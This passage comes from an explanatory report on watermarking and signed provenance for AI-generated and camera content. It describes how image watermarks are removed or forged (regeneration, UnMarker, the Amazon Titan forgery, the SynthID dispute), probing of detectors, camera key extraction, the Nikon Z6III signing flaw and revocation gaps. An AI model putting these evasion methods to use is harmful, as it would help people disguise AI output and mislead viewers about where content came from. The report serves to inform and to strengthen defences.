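where α is the false positive rate and Φ gives the area under a bell curve. When α is 0.1%, a ratio Δ/σ of 1 limits detection to about 2%, and a ratio of 4 limits it to about 82%.

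The limit is weaker than it looks when noise is added to raw pixels, because Δ adds up over the whole picture. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and shifting each of them by one level gives a Δ of about 887. Noise large enough to hide a change of that size would ruin the picture. Regeneration avoids this problem because many image models work on a compressed description of the picture, which keeps what a viewer would notice and drops most of the rest. A mark designed to be invisible changes that description only slightly, so much less noise is needed to hide it.

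This suggests that a mark should change something viewers do notice, and Zhao and colleagues recommended such *semantic* watermarks as a defence. One example, Tree-Ring, puts its pattern into the random noise from which an image generator starts, so the mark influences the picture's layout. Google can't easily do this with SynthID, which adds its mark after the picture is finished so that one system can cover every model Google runs.

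Semantic marks can be removed too. UnMarker, a tool by Andre Kassis and a colleague at the University of Waterloo, finds unusual patterns in how an image's brightness varies at different scales and disrupts them. It needs neither a detector nor any knowledge of the scheme. In the 2025 paper, it cut detection rates for the semantic schemes to 43% or less. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reported that the tool worked more than half the time, and that SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature were among the marks tested. A removal rate of a little over half can be enough, because someone with several versions of the same fake needs only one that works.

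The organisers of a 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested removal more systematically. Entrants knew which scheme had marked each picture in only one of the two tracks. The winning team used generative models in both tracks and removed 95.7% of the marks with very little loss of quality. The contest used marks from the research literature, so the result shows how weak that generation of schemes was, but it may not apply to commercial systems hardened against such attacks.

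Gowal and colleagues list regeneration among the tools they expect attackers to use. They say they made SynthID robust against weak, off-the-shelf regeneration models, but their published detection rates cover only 30 everyday changes, such as rotation, compression and photo filters. Those rates are weak evidence of how SynthID would hold up against regeneration by a strong image model. Their stated aim is to make attacks by outsiders without access to the networks computationally infeasible at scale, so Google may not be promising to prevent someone from removing the watermark from a single picture.

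The cost of removing watermarks from many images may not deter people for long either. If redrawing a picture took one minute on a rented graphics chip at $2 an hour, redrawing a million would cost about $33,000. The main limit on a large campaign would be the quality of the results. Someone hiding the origin of a fake photograph may accept a few odd details that an illustrator passing off AI work as their own might not.

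### Forgery without a stolen secret

Forgers of image watermarks have often succeeded without relying on anyone's carelessness, though the history of cryptography suggests that forgers usually need it. In 2023, the University of Maryland's *Watermarks Aren’t the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation* reported that a team there had removed marks and inserted fake ones into unmarked pictures. In December 2024, Andreas Müller and colleagues in Germany showed that a single marked picture was enough to forge two semantic watermarks, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. The forger did not need the model that had made the picture and used an unrelated one instead. These were tests on research schemes.

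Semantic watermarks were meant to withstand regeneration. They carry their signal in the broad structure of the picture, which makes them robust but also easy to copy, because other image models can read and reproduce that structure. Pixel-level watermarks that depend on the image's content are harder to copy but easier to remove by regeneration.

The same year, the security company HiddenLayer forged the watermark of a deployed product, Amazon's Titan image generator. Titan added an invisible mark to its pictures, and Amazon offered customers a tool to detect it. HiddenLayer could put the mark on any picture, and Amazon's tool would then report with high confidence that Titan had made it. The same method removed the mark from real Titan pictures. The researchers compared pictures with and without the mark, which they could obtain as ordinary customers. Amazon fixed the problem in September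 2024, before HiddenLayer published its findings.

This was a design failure, since no one at Amazon had leaked a secret or ignored a procedure, as far as the published account shows. A customer who can submit a picture and get back a marked copy has the pairs of unmarked and marked images that help an attacker most. Gowal and colleagues treat such pairs as a serious advantage for attackers of any scheme that, like SynthID, adds its mark after the image is generated. Google's own services can keep the unmarked version private, but a partner company that runs the encoder on its own pictures necessarily has both versions.

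They also describe a defence against forgery that does not depend on the pattern. The provider stores a compact fingerprint of every picture it generates, and accepts a mark as genuine only if the picture also resembles one in the store. A forger who stamps the mark on a news photograph would fail, because Google never generated anything like it. But storage costs money, and a larger store produces more accidental matches, so the provider has to delete fingerprints after some time, and pictures older than that lose the protection.

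### The SynthID dispute of 2026

In March 2026, a developer using the name Aloshdenny published a project and claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID's image watermark. The Verge's *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* (2026) brought the claim to a wide audience on 14 April. Aloshdenny claimed to have recovered the watermark's pattern from Gemini-generated images, using signal processing and no inside access, and to be able to weaken the mark or add it to images that AI had not made.

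The developer claimed less than the headlines suggested, admitting to being unable to delete the mark and saying the best result was to "confuse the decoder enough that it gives up". The developer also praised SynthID's engineering. Google still disputed the claim, and its spokesperson Myriam Khan said it was incorrect to say the tool "can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". The two statements are largely compatible, because a tool that sometimes confuses the decoder does not systematically remove anything. Weatherbed, who wrote The Verge's article, had not tried the tool and thought it had not made removal possible for unskilled people.

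The Verge put the number of pictures at 200, while PPC Land reported an analysis of about 123,000, perhaps from a different stage of the project. PPC Land also gave the main result, a 91% drop in the pattern's "phase coherence" with no visible loss of image quality. That figure measures how much of the developer's own estimate of the pattern was left. It doesn't measure how often Google's decoder stopped finding the mark, which is the only number that would settle whether the attack worked.

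The developer relied on nearly blank pictures, in which little except the mark is visible, and this gives two further reasons to doubt the claim. PPC Land says Google deliberately leaves such pictures unmarked. If that is true of Gemini, the recovered pattern might come from something else in the way Google makes or stores images. If Google did mark them, the pattern may be genuine but specific to blank pictures, since the encoder is supposed to adapt it to the content. The claim could still be true, because a pattern that depends only partly on content would still be partly recoverable, and Google has not published how strongly SynthID's pattern depends on content.

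An outsider could not easily test any of this in April. Google had released neither the decoder nor its weights, and its dedicated detector was open only to approved testers from a waiting list. The Gemini app answered questions about SynthID, but unreliably. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) reported that in January Gemini gave contradictory answers about whether Google's AI had altered a White House picture of an arrested activist in tears. In July, fact-checkers at Lead Stories (2026) found an apparent bug that made Gemini repeat the first file's result for every file uploaded in the same conversation. Google told them on 16 July that it had fixed the problem.

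Anyone who tested the developer's tool in one long conversation with Gemini could have got the wrong result for every picture after the first, so a failed attack might have looked successful, or the reverse. The bug is a clear failure of practice, because the fault was in the software that passed on the detector's result, and the watermark itself may have been working perfectly. Anderson found a similar problem at British banks, where ordinary program errors probably caused more wrong debits than clever thieves did.

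By the end of July, press coverage had shifted in Google's favour, as the title of Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) indicates. A French article, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, says the watermark is particularly resistant to edits and compression. Google had already documented this robustness to ordinary changes, and a watermark that has it can still be vulnerable to a tailored attack. Judging by the public evidence, Aloshdenny's project probably found something real about SynthID's pattern but did not demonstrate reliable removal or forgery.

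### When everyone has a detector

Concern about giving people watermark detectors predates AI images. In 2002, Miller warned in *Is Asymmetric Watermarking Necessary or Sufficient?* that access to a detector "significantly simplifies" removal of every watermark known at the time. The entertainment industry then wanted a detector in every DVD recorder and music player so that the machines could refuse to copy marked works.

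Some designers hoped to solve the problem by using different secrets for marking and detecting, as digital signatures do. Miller argued that this wouldn't be enough, because an attacker doesn't need to know how the mark was added, only where the boundary between marked and unmarked lies, and the detector contains that information. The attacker can then look for the nearest unmarked point. In one of Miller's examples, the result was closer to the original work than the marked version, so the attack improved the quality.

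According to Miller, a public detector is safe only if the nearest unmarked version is so different from the original that nobody would want it, or if finding that version takes an infeasible amount of computing. Miller knew of no system that met either condition. The security proof for diffusion watermarks published in 2026 offers something like the first, but only against attackers who can change a picture by a limited amount. Miller's argument also applies to publicly checkable text marks such as the one Fairoze and colleagues proposed, which prevent outsiders from forging a mark but not from removing it.

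Attackers cannot open Google's detector as they could the one in a DVD recorder. The website Google launched in October 2026 lets people submit files and see the result, but the decoder stays on Google's servers. This rules out the direct methods Miller described, leaving attackers to submit many slightly different versions of a picture and see which ones the detector still recognises.

An attacker can learn a lot from a detector's yes-or-no answers about images. Since about 2018, researchers have used such answers to fool image classifiers, adjusting a picture along the classifier's decision boundary until it is only just misclassified. This usually takes thousands of queries per picture. Milis and colleagues found that a yes-or-no detector helped attackers only modestly with text, but images may be more vulnerable because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts.

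Google has taken precautions against this. Besides banning bulk checks by software, it requires users to sign in and limits the number of daily checks, according to Rijo. For a picture, the site reports only whether it found a mark, without a score. For audio and video, it also reports which segments carry one, which helps a journalist with a spliced recording but gives an attacker more information. Google keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours. If it uses the signatures to look for abuse, it could notice repeated uploads of the same picture with small changes.

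These rules make attacks slower and easier to notice, but not impossible. An attack that took 10,000 queries would be 1% of the million verification requests Google receives each day across its services, so it might not stand out unless Google was looking for it. But Google can observe attempts made through its website and retrain the decoder when it sees a new attack, whereas it couldn't observe someone working on a stolen decoder.

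Averaging, regeneration and UnMarker all work without a detector, so keeping the detector private would not have stopped them. But a public detector lets attackers check their results and keep only the images on which the attack worked, as it would for people forging text watermarks. This helps attackers a lot when an attack works about half the time.

However, a private detector would have helped hardly anyone who saw the false McConnell picture. Tom Goldstein, a Maryland computer scientist who also worked on the two-list text watermark, has defended watermarking by saying it is fine "to have a system that can only detect some things", in the University of Maryland's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*. His Maryland colleague Soheil Feizi doubted that watermarking was a good use of companies' resources. Goldstein's argument works only if people who see crude fakes can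 check them, which requires some kind of public detector.

Public access also lets outsiders find the detector's mistakes. Two weeks after the website opened, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's tool had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The denials don't prove that every label was wrong, because an editing app can use AI without the user thinking much about it, and SynthID marks edited pictures too. But if the labels were wrong, five in two weeks would be worrying for a system whose false alarms Google calls very rare. With a closed detector, the politicians would have been in much the same position as the bank customers who knew they had not made a withdrawal but couldn't show it.

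A forged mark on a genuine photograph would produce the same label, and the person in the picture would have no simple way to tell a forgery from a decoder error. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, worries about the opposite mistake, that people will put too much trust in content that a check has passed as genuine. Wider access makes both mistakes more common because more people run checks, but it also lets more people notice them.

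The ban on bulk checking makes Google's error rate hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 unmarked pictures in a row without a false alarm. Uploading them by hand under a daily limit would take a long time, and the result would be out of date as soon as Google changed the decoder. Google could let a few independent laboratories run such tests in bulk. This would add little risk, because Google would know the laboratories and the pictures they submitted would never have had a watermark to remove.

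## Signed provenance from cameras and software

Signed photographs avoid some of the problems with Google's image detector, because a signature check is exact and anyone can run it as often as they like. Attackers have extracted keys from cameras or got a camera to sign a picture it did not take, but no published attack has broken a signature algorithm.

### Keys inside earlier cameras

Years before C2PA existed, Canon and Nikon sold cameras, mainly for police, insurers and the press, that attached data for checking whether a photograph had been altered. Canon's system used a keyed hash, a short number that the camera computes from the file and a secret key. Someone who alters the picture can't compute the new number without the key. But checking the hash requires the same key, as with the text watermarks that Google and Anthropic use, and Canon had to put that key in cameras it sold to the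 public.

In November 2010 Dmitry Sklyarov of ElcomSoft, a Russian software company, reported extracting the secret keys from Canon cameras. ElcomSoft published doctored pictures that Canon's own verification kit accepted as originals, including one of an astronaut planting a Soviet flag on the moon. The attack required a camera and a lot of skill in reverse engineering, but it did not require breaking the hash function. According to ElcomSoft, Canon could not fix the cameras it had already sold.

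Nikon used a true digital signature, so its checking software needed only the public key. The private key still had to be inside the camera. In April 2011 ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted that key too, and Nikon's software accepted ElcomSoft's fakes as genuine. ElcomSoft blamed the way the cameras handled the key and said the weakness affected every Nikon model that supported the system.

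The Nikon case was a failure of practice, because a signature scheme works only if its owner keeps the private key secret. Canon's is harder to classify, because its designers chose a method that left every customer holding a secret that could be used for forgery. If many cameras share a secret and it leaks, nobody can revoke it without also discrediting the genuine photographs made with it. C2PA allows each camera its own certificate, so an issuer can revoke one without affecting the others. Keeping keys secret is easier for AI companies than for camera makers, because AI companies can sign files on their own servers and never have to give customers a key.

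### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon's second attempt used C2PA. On 27 August 2025 Nikon (2025) released version 2.00 of the firmware, or built-in software, for its Z6III camera, which introduced the Nikon Authenticity Service. The service was aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. Owners applied for a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and loaded it onto the camera, which would then sign their photographs. The certificate came from an outside issuer, according to Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*. Nikon said the signatures would let owners prove that a picture came from a Nikon camera.

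About a week later Adam Horshack, a photographer who tests cameras, found that the Z6III would sign pictures it had not taken. The camera can blend several exposures into one, and the user can supply an existing file as one of them. The firmware did not check whether that file came from the same camera, so the signed picture could have come entirely from another source.

"Obviously I haven't compromised the underlying C2PA cryptographic mechanism itself", Horshack wrote, as quoted in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III*. Horshack described the blending mode as a "soft target", an ordinary feature that nobody had hardened against misuse.

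Nikon first replied that it was investigating. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that the function was technically still in beta, although it was open to the public. Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September, eight days after the release, and suspended the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) published the notice the next day.

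Later that month Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The camera signed an exact digital copy of the image, not a photograph of a screen. This took more effort than the first test, including some programming. Horshack used two Z6III cameras, which then cost about $2,700 each, and had only the access that any owner has.

Nikon then emailed its users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. The email, printed in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, said the credentials on early adopters' pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Photographers who had done nothing wrong lost that proof for genuine pictures, much as DigiNotar's honest customers lost their certificates.

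In September 2025 Thom Hogan, who has long written about Nikon cameras, expected a fix "probably soon", in Zsystemuser's *Content Inauthentication*. The service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Firmware version 2.01 came out in October 2026, more than a year after the suspension. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists its changes, which include fixes for overexposed bursts and for freezing with older lenses but nothing about provenance. One obvious fix is for the camera to refuse to sign blended pictures, so the delay suggests that Nikon is reworking more than one shooting mode, or that the service isn't a priority. Nikon has not publicly explained the delay.

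The Nikon flaw counts as a practice failure, though not a simple one. C2PA's notes list misuse of a legitimate signing product as a known threat, with a camera as the example, and advise makers to check data before their products sign it. Nikon's firmware skipped such a check. But the notes are not binding, and they deal mainly with false entries in the record. They also describe an attacker who feeds false data into a camera between the lens and the processor. Horshack got the same result through the menus, without opening the camera.

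Nikon had also anticipated part of the problem, and said in its launch announcement that the camera does not attach provenance to pictures edited in-camera. Blending a photograph with someone else's file is surely editing, but the firmware treated the result as a new photograph.

### Why revoked certificates went on working

Suspending the service stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates but did not remove those already on cameras. A C2PA camera stores its private key and certificate on the device so that a photographer can work without an internet connection, and C2PA's *FAQs* present this as a feature. The Z6III deleted its certificate only when it next connected to Nikon's cloud, so a forger could keep the certificate by staying offline.

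Programs that check signatures have to query the issuer to find out whether a certificate has been revoked, and the standard open-source tools did not do this unless the user changed a setting. Horshack's pictures still passed on the checking websites after Nikon had revoked the certificates. When Horshack made the tool query the issuer, the pictures failed, as they should. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could by then, and asked the developers of one widely used checking tool to turn the query on by default.

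The tools followed the rules. Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, still makes the online check optional. C2PA gives privacy as the reason, since the check can reveal to an observer which file someone is viewing. A program that skips the check must record this, but the standard treats the omission as information, not as a failure, so the file can still pass.

In the terms used for watermarks, this second problem is a design failure, because the pug image would still pass even if the issuer revoked the certificate on time and the checking program did everything C2PA requires. The privacy concern is real, particularly in countries where looking at certain material is dangerous. But revocation exists to protect against stolen keys, and it gives little protection when most programs ignore it.

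When software signs a file under C2PA, it can ask the certificate's issuer for a signed answer that the certificate is in good standing, and store that answer in the record with a trusted time-stamp. A checking program can then verify both offline, even years later. The record needs the issuer's answer because a time-stamp shows when somebody signed, not whether the issuer had already revoked the certificate by then. *Trust lists*, published by the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group founded by Adobe and others that promotes the standard, leaves out this condition and says that time-stamps alone mean programs need not ask about revocation.

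A stored answer from the issuer can't reflect a key theft discovered later. Suppose a thief copies a key on 10 March and signs a fake on 12 March, attaching a trusted time-stamp and the issuer's answer that the certificate is good. The owner notices the theft on 20 March, and the issuer revokes the certificate. A program that relies on the stored answer will accept the fake indefinitely. A program that asks online will also accept it if the issuer dates the revocation to 20 March, because the rules protect signatures made before that date. For the online check to catch the fake, the issuer has to work out when the theft happened and date the revocation to then.

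If a signature has no time-stamp, a program that checks for revocation must reject it once the issuer reports the certificate as revoked, even if the photograph is genuine. Many genuine photographs have no time-stamp because a camera in the field usually can't reach a time-stamping service when it takes a picture. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, avoids some of this by generating trusted time-stamps on the device and using a new key for each photograph, so revoking one of those certificates affects only one picture. That design depends on secure chips that many cameras do not have, and it would not have prevented Nikon's flaw, in which the camera signed images it should not have.

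### What makers, issuers and checking programs have to do

Several organisations must act before a program can accept a signature. A maker that wants its camera or software to sign files applies to C2PA's conformance programme, which opened in June 2025. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the maker signs a legal agreement and submits diagrams and documents showing how the product creates and stores keys and resists misuse. If C2PA accepts the product, it joins a public list and can get certificates from approved issuers.

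Each certificate includes an *assurance level*, which indicates how confident a user can be that the product signs only what it is meant to sign. There are currently two levels, and the higher one requires stronger protection, such as keys held in secure hardware. A particular device can have a lower level than the highest its model could reach.

C2PA launched the programme without full audits. In May 2025, one of its leaders told an industry group that participants would at first self-certify that they met the requirements, because auditing is complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly, according to Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025). C2PA's FAQs say that the programme holds products to "stringent technical and security requirements" and that an authority vets them. Both accounts can be true if the authority mostly reads what the maker has written. Such a review can find a key stored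 in the wrong place, but it would probably miss an overlooked combination of menu settings.

Issuers also have to qualify. The trust list became official in January 2024 with version 2.0 of the standard, but C2PA (2025) acknowledged that until recently the list in use was an unofficial one it maintained internally. The conformance programme now runs the official list, and any issuer that meets its certificate policy can apply. A separate list covers time-stamping services.

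The changeover from C2PA's interim list to its official list is incomplete. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, and certificates on it remain acceptable until they expire. After the freeze, the Content Authenticity Initiative's public Verify website, the best-known checking site, was still using the interim list. Photos from a new camera whose certificate issuer appears only on the official list would therefore get a warning there, while files from older products that never went through the programme would pass. C2PA says that checking programs should tell users which list a file relies on.

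The table sets out who is responsible for each step. None of these steps is part of the cryptography.

| Step | Who must do it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the signing key where others can't copy it | Maker | A thief can sign any file, as ElcomSoft did with Nikon's earlier system |
| Sign only what the product itself recorded or made | Maker | False pictures get genuine signatures, as with the Z6III |
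| Give certificates only to products that qualify | Issuer | An impostor can sign as a trusted product |
| Revoke promptly, with the right date | Issuer | Forgeries signed before that date still pass |
| Use the current trust list | Checking program | Good files get warnings, or files from dropped issuers pass |
| Ask about revocation, or check a stored answer | Checking program | Revoked certificates go on working |

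C2PA says in its FAQs that faking Content Credentials would mean breaking current cryptographic standards, "an infeasible task with today's technology". Horshack faked them with a memory card. C2PA's claim is true in the narrow sense that nobody can produce a valid signature without access to a key, but readers will take it to mean that a picture with valid credentials is genuine. C2PA is more candid in its security notes, where it says that someone with a stolen key can attach false records to any file, and that these will pass verification until the issuer revokes the key and the checker learns of it.

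Critics have concentrated on how makers test their products. Hogan argued that Nikon was to blame for the trouble because it released firmware without letting outside technical experts try it, and that outsiders who do find faults have no formal way to report them. Hogan thought Nikon would likely object that outside testing would slow updates and lead to leaks about future products. A *Photo news* column on the German technology site heise went further, arguing that C2PA's members should check each other's new firmware for such gaps, even if that delays a launch. Horshack found the fault within days of the public release, which is a good reason to think that outside testers would have caught it earlier. Competing companies may be less willing to share their unreleased cameras with each other than with a few hired experts.

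Hogan also wrote that content authentication has to be completely secure against unusual cases. That standard is too high, because no deployed security system meets it. Heise's column takes the more sensible view that every system has loopholes and that security is a continuing process, which buying a particular camera can't complete. According to the column, the harm from the Nikon flaw is probably small, since few people yet use signed photographs. The same flaw would matter much more if newspapers or courts routinely accepted a valid signature as proof.

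### What a valid signature can't show

Even if the maker, the issuer and the checking program all do their jobs, the scene may be false. One example is the photographed television, which C2PA groups with optical illusions as a threat based on human assumptions.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* has the most direct answer to this problem, a check that the camera recorded a real three-dimensional subject instead of a flat image on a screen. In December 2026 the service covered only still photographs. The check makes photographing a screen, the easiest trick, harder, but it would not catch a staged scene, because actors on a set are three-dimensional too.

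Heise's column disputes that photographing a monitor is much of a threat, because the record can also show who took the picture, where and when. It argues that a picture of the US president would convince nobody if the record showed that an unknown person took it in a small German town, but would be more credible if the record showed a well-known agency photographer outside the White House. This is a fair description of how a picture editor works. It gives less help to a stranger who films a shooting on a phone, has no reputation and may want to leave out name and location for safety. The core C2PA signature identifies the device but not the person, so the column's argument relies on information that the record doesn't have to contain.

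In September 2026 Apple introduced Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that does not use C2PA's trust system. The phone signs the pixel data at the sensor, and Apple's cloud servers then develop the picture and add Apple's signature, as InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reported. Signing this early should close the gap found in Nikon's system, because no later camera feature can insert a foreign file. Apple promises to verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw", but developers immediately objected that a photo of a screen would also pass. They also pointed out that users must trust Apple's cloud to keep them anonymous.

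Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, welcomed the feature but thought it left some questions open. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalled that the group began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years earlier, after people claimed that real footage from places like Syria was fake. Signing at capture is valuable for countering such claims, even though it can't rule out staging, because someone who dismisses a signed video as AI-generated has to explain how a real camera came to record it.

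If people got used to trusting signed pictures, they would also be less likely to believe an honest witness whose old phone can't sign photos than a liar whose phone can. The World Privacy Forum, a research group critical of C2PA, argues that the absence of a provenance record can count against a piece of content, and notes that C2PA's own study of possible harms includes the suppression of speech.

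A failed check is ambiguous as well. The C2PA standard notes that when the hash in a record doesn't match the file, the program can't tell whether somebody altered the file or it found the wrong record. The standard now covers plain text too, where the ambiguity is worse. A reader who copies one paragraph from a signed article may copy the record with it, and the check then fails because the hash covers the whole article. The standard recommends that programs report such text as a fragment where they can. Without that label, an accurate quotation and an altered one give the same result.

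### When the signature and the watermark disagree

Many AI-made pictures now carry both a signed record and a watermark. Separate programs check the two, so both checks can succeed on one file and still point to different origins. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, a 2026 paper, produced files with a valid C2PA record that presented the picture as a person's work and a watermark that identified it as AI-made. The method used ordinary editing steps and broke no cryptography. It worked because C2PA's rules let signing software leave out the statement that AI was involved.

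The researchers then ran both checks together on 3,500 test images and correctly sorted every one by which marks it had and whether they agreed. That is a good reason for sites that check images to read both marks, but they need access to the watermark detector to do so, and Google doesn't allow bulk checks on its public one. The test also doesn't settle what a site should conclude when the marks contradict each other.

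In the researchers' files, the signed record was misleading and the watermark was right. The reverse happens when somebody forges a watermark onto a genuine photograph, as HiddenLayer was able to do with the watermark from Amazon's image generator. Sometimes neither is wrong. For example, a picture editor might remove a lamp post from a signed news photograph with an AI tool that adds a watermark, then save the result in software that records only "edited". Watermark detectors also make mistakes, so a news agency that checked a large archive of genuine signed photographs would probably find some contradictions. A contradiction is therefore a reason to investigate a picture, but poor grounds for rejecting it.

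C2PA's rules do little to connect a signed record to a watermark. If a record states that the signing software added an identifying watermark, a checking program must check that the record also has an entry describing the watermark. The rules for that step do not require the program to look for the watermark in the pixels.

C2PA also uses watermarks to recover records, because files often lose them. A company can store a copy of the record online and put a watermark in the picture that points to it. If somebody strips the record from the file, a program reads the watermark and fetches the stored copy. According to C2PA's security notes, an attacker could give a false picture the same identifying mark as a genuine one, and the program would then fetch the genuine picture's record for the fake. A failed exact-hash check would not identify the fake, because honest copies that have been resized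 also fail it, and the method is meant to work for them. The best protection is probably to show viewers the original picture from the stored record next to the copy, so that they can compare the two.

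## Marks that are stripped, switched off or never applied

C2PA needs a way to recover lost records because ordinary software routinely drops them, even when nobody is trying to remove them. Marks are also missing when a customer has changed a setting or when nobody added one.

### How a file loses its record

An image file stores the signed record with other descriptive data, separate from the compressed picture. When someone uploads a photo, the platform's software usually decodes the picture, shrinks it and writes several new files for different screens. The new files lack the record unless an engineer has set the software up to handle it. Many platforms drop descriptive data on purpose, because it can include where someone took the photo. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, reports that technicians at the Content Authenticity Initiative admit that platforms commonly delete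 or corrupt the data during uploads.

Saving a file again in a program that doesn't support the standard also removes the file's provenance record. A screenshot doesn't carry the record over, because the phone makes a new picture from what is on the display.

To preserve provenance in a smaller copy of a file, the platform has to check the original record, then sign a new one that lists the original as its source. If it only copied the old record, the check would fail because the hash in that record belongs to the original file. Signing a new record takes a signing key, a certificate and engineering work for every file format, and it earns the platform very little.

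For C2PA these are out-of-scope losses, but some platforms had promised more.

### What tests of the platforms found

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post made a clip in October 2025 with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that its signed record named OpenAI as the issuer. The newspaper then posted the clip on eight platforms with the default settings. None of them kept the record or let users see it. Only YouTube gave any warning, the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to open. One clip can't give a failure rate, but the result leaves little doubt that platforms usually failed to keep these records at the time.

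TikTok and LinkedIn said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but they failed to do so. This was a failure of deployment practice in their own labelling systems, since C2PA worked as specified.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran larger audits. Over three weeks in 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool.

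In 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved.

Several things have to go right before a user sees a label:

$$\text{labelled share}=p_{\text{marked}}\times p_{\text{kept}}\times p_{\text{read}}\times p_{\text{shown}}$$

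Each *p* is the chance that one step works, given that the earlier ones did. If all four steps work 90% of the time, 66% of AI content gets a label, which is close to the best result in the 2026 audit. If each works 60% of the time, 13% gets a label, which is close to Instagram's share.

The audits offer some clues about which steps fail. In 2026, Meta did not seem to be attaching Content Credentials to files from its own meta.ai site, so those files apparently failed at the first step, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally, so a missing label doesn't prove that the platform lost the mark. All the content in the 2026 audit came from three companies that had promised to mark their output, and nobody had tried to disguise it, so the platforms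 probably label a smaller share of AI content overall than the audit found.

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), recommends that platforms show C2PA records by default and keep the details of where someone edited a file. It also recommends that AI companies add a watermark that leads back to a stored copy of the record, as C2PA allows. Young, Vaughan and colleagues expect this to defeat hobbyists but not governments.

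From January 2027, California will require large platforms to look for provenance data in the files they distribute, show it to users, and keep it where that is technically feasible. A platform that strips records out of habit will then be breaking a rule, so a loss that C2PA treats as out of scope will become a failure of the platform's practice. Young and colleagues warn that the wording covers any widely adopted standard for such data, which could include older, unsigned kinds that anyone can edit. Platforms might then show false information about a picture's origin.

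Meta's platforms have meanwhile made users more responsible for labelling AI content. Instagram did this for creators' AI images and videos on 2 December 2026 (Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026), and Facebook is limiting the reach of AI content that has no label (Hutchinson, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, 2026). A creator who wants to deceive people won't add the label, so Facebook's rule works only where it can recognise AI content by other means. The easiest of these would have been a record that Facebook dropped on upload. X is testing automatic detection and tagging (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026).

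### Settings that weaken a mark or leave it out

Anthropic says that the output of six Claude models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably carry its text watermark if a customer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. These settings control how freely a model chooses its words. Temperature makes likely tokens more or less dominant. Top-p limits the model to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, and top-k limits it to a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

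Suppose a model would choose one word 80% of the time and another 20%. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them, which gives 94% and 6%. The entropy of the choice falls from 0.72 bits to 0.32, which removes more than half of the room for a watermark. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most likely word, which leaves no room for a watermark.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's warning covers any change from the defaults, including one that gives the model more freedom. It may have been harder to make the watermark work with every setting on older models. Either way, a customer who uses a setting Anthropic offers hasn't departed from any specification, so the loss of the watermark is a design failure, even though Anthropic documents it.

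OpenAI's gap is larger. It leaves the text mark off in its API, which other companies use to build products on its models, until a customer turns it on. Rijo quotes OpenAI as saying that customers can "decide how watermarking fits their transparency obligations". If a company with its own marking duty under EU law leaves the mark off and uses no other marking method, that is a practice failure. A company outside the EU that does the same breaks no rule, so its unmarked text is an out-of-scope loss.

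The same applies to ChatGPT. If a student in Lisbon and a student in Toronto handed in identical ChatGPT essays, only the one from Lisbon would be likely to carry a mark. OpenAI has not said which ChatGPT and Codex text is eligible, or which models API customers can use with the mark, so outsiders can't estimate how much of the text its models generate goes unmarked.

Marking of files has similar gaps. OpenAI says coverage of its images and audio varies by product, model, file type and export method. When the Washington Post ran its test, the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. Claude adds signed records only on platforms that offer its file-making features. Its text watermark is also available on Google Cloud, but its signed records are not.

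### Models with no mark at all

A text watermark is usually part of the software that picks each token, not part of the model. Someone who runs an open model on a home computer also chooses that software, so the text has no watermark unless they want one.

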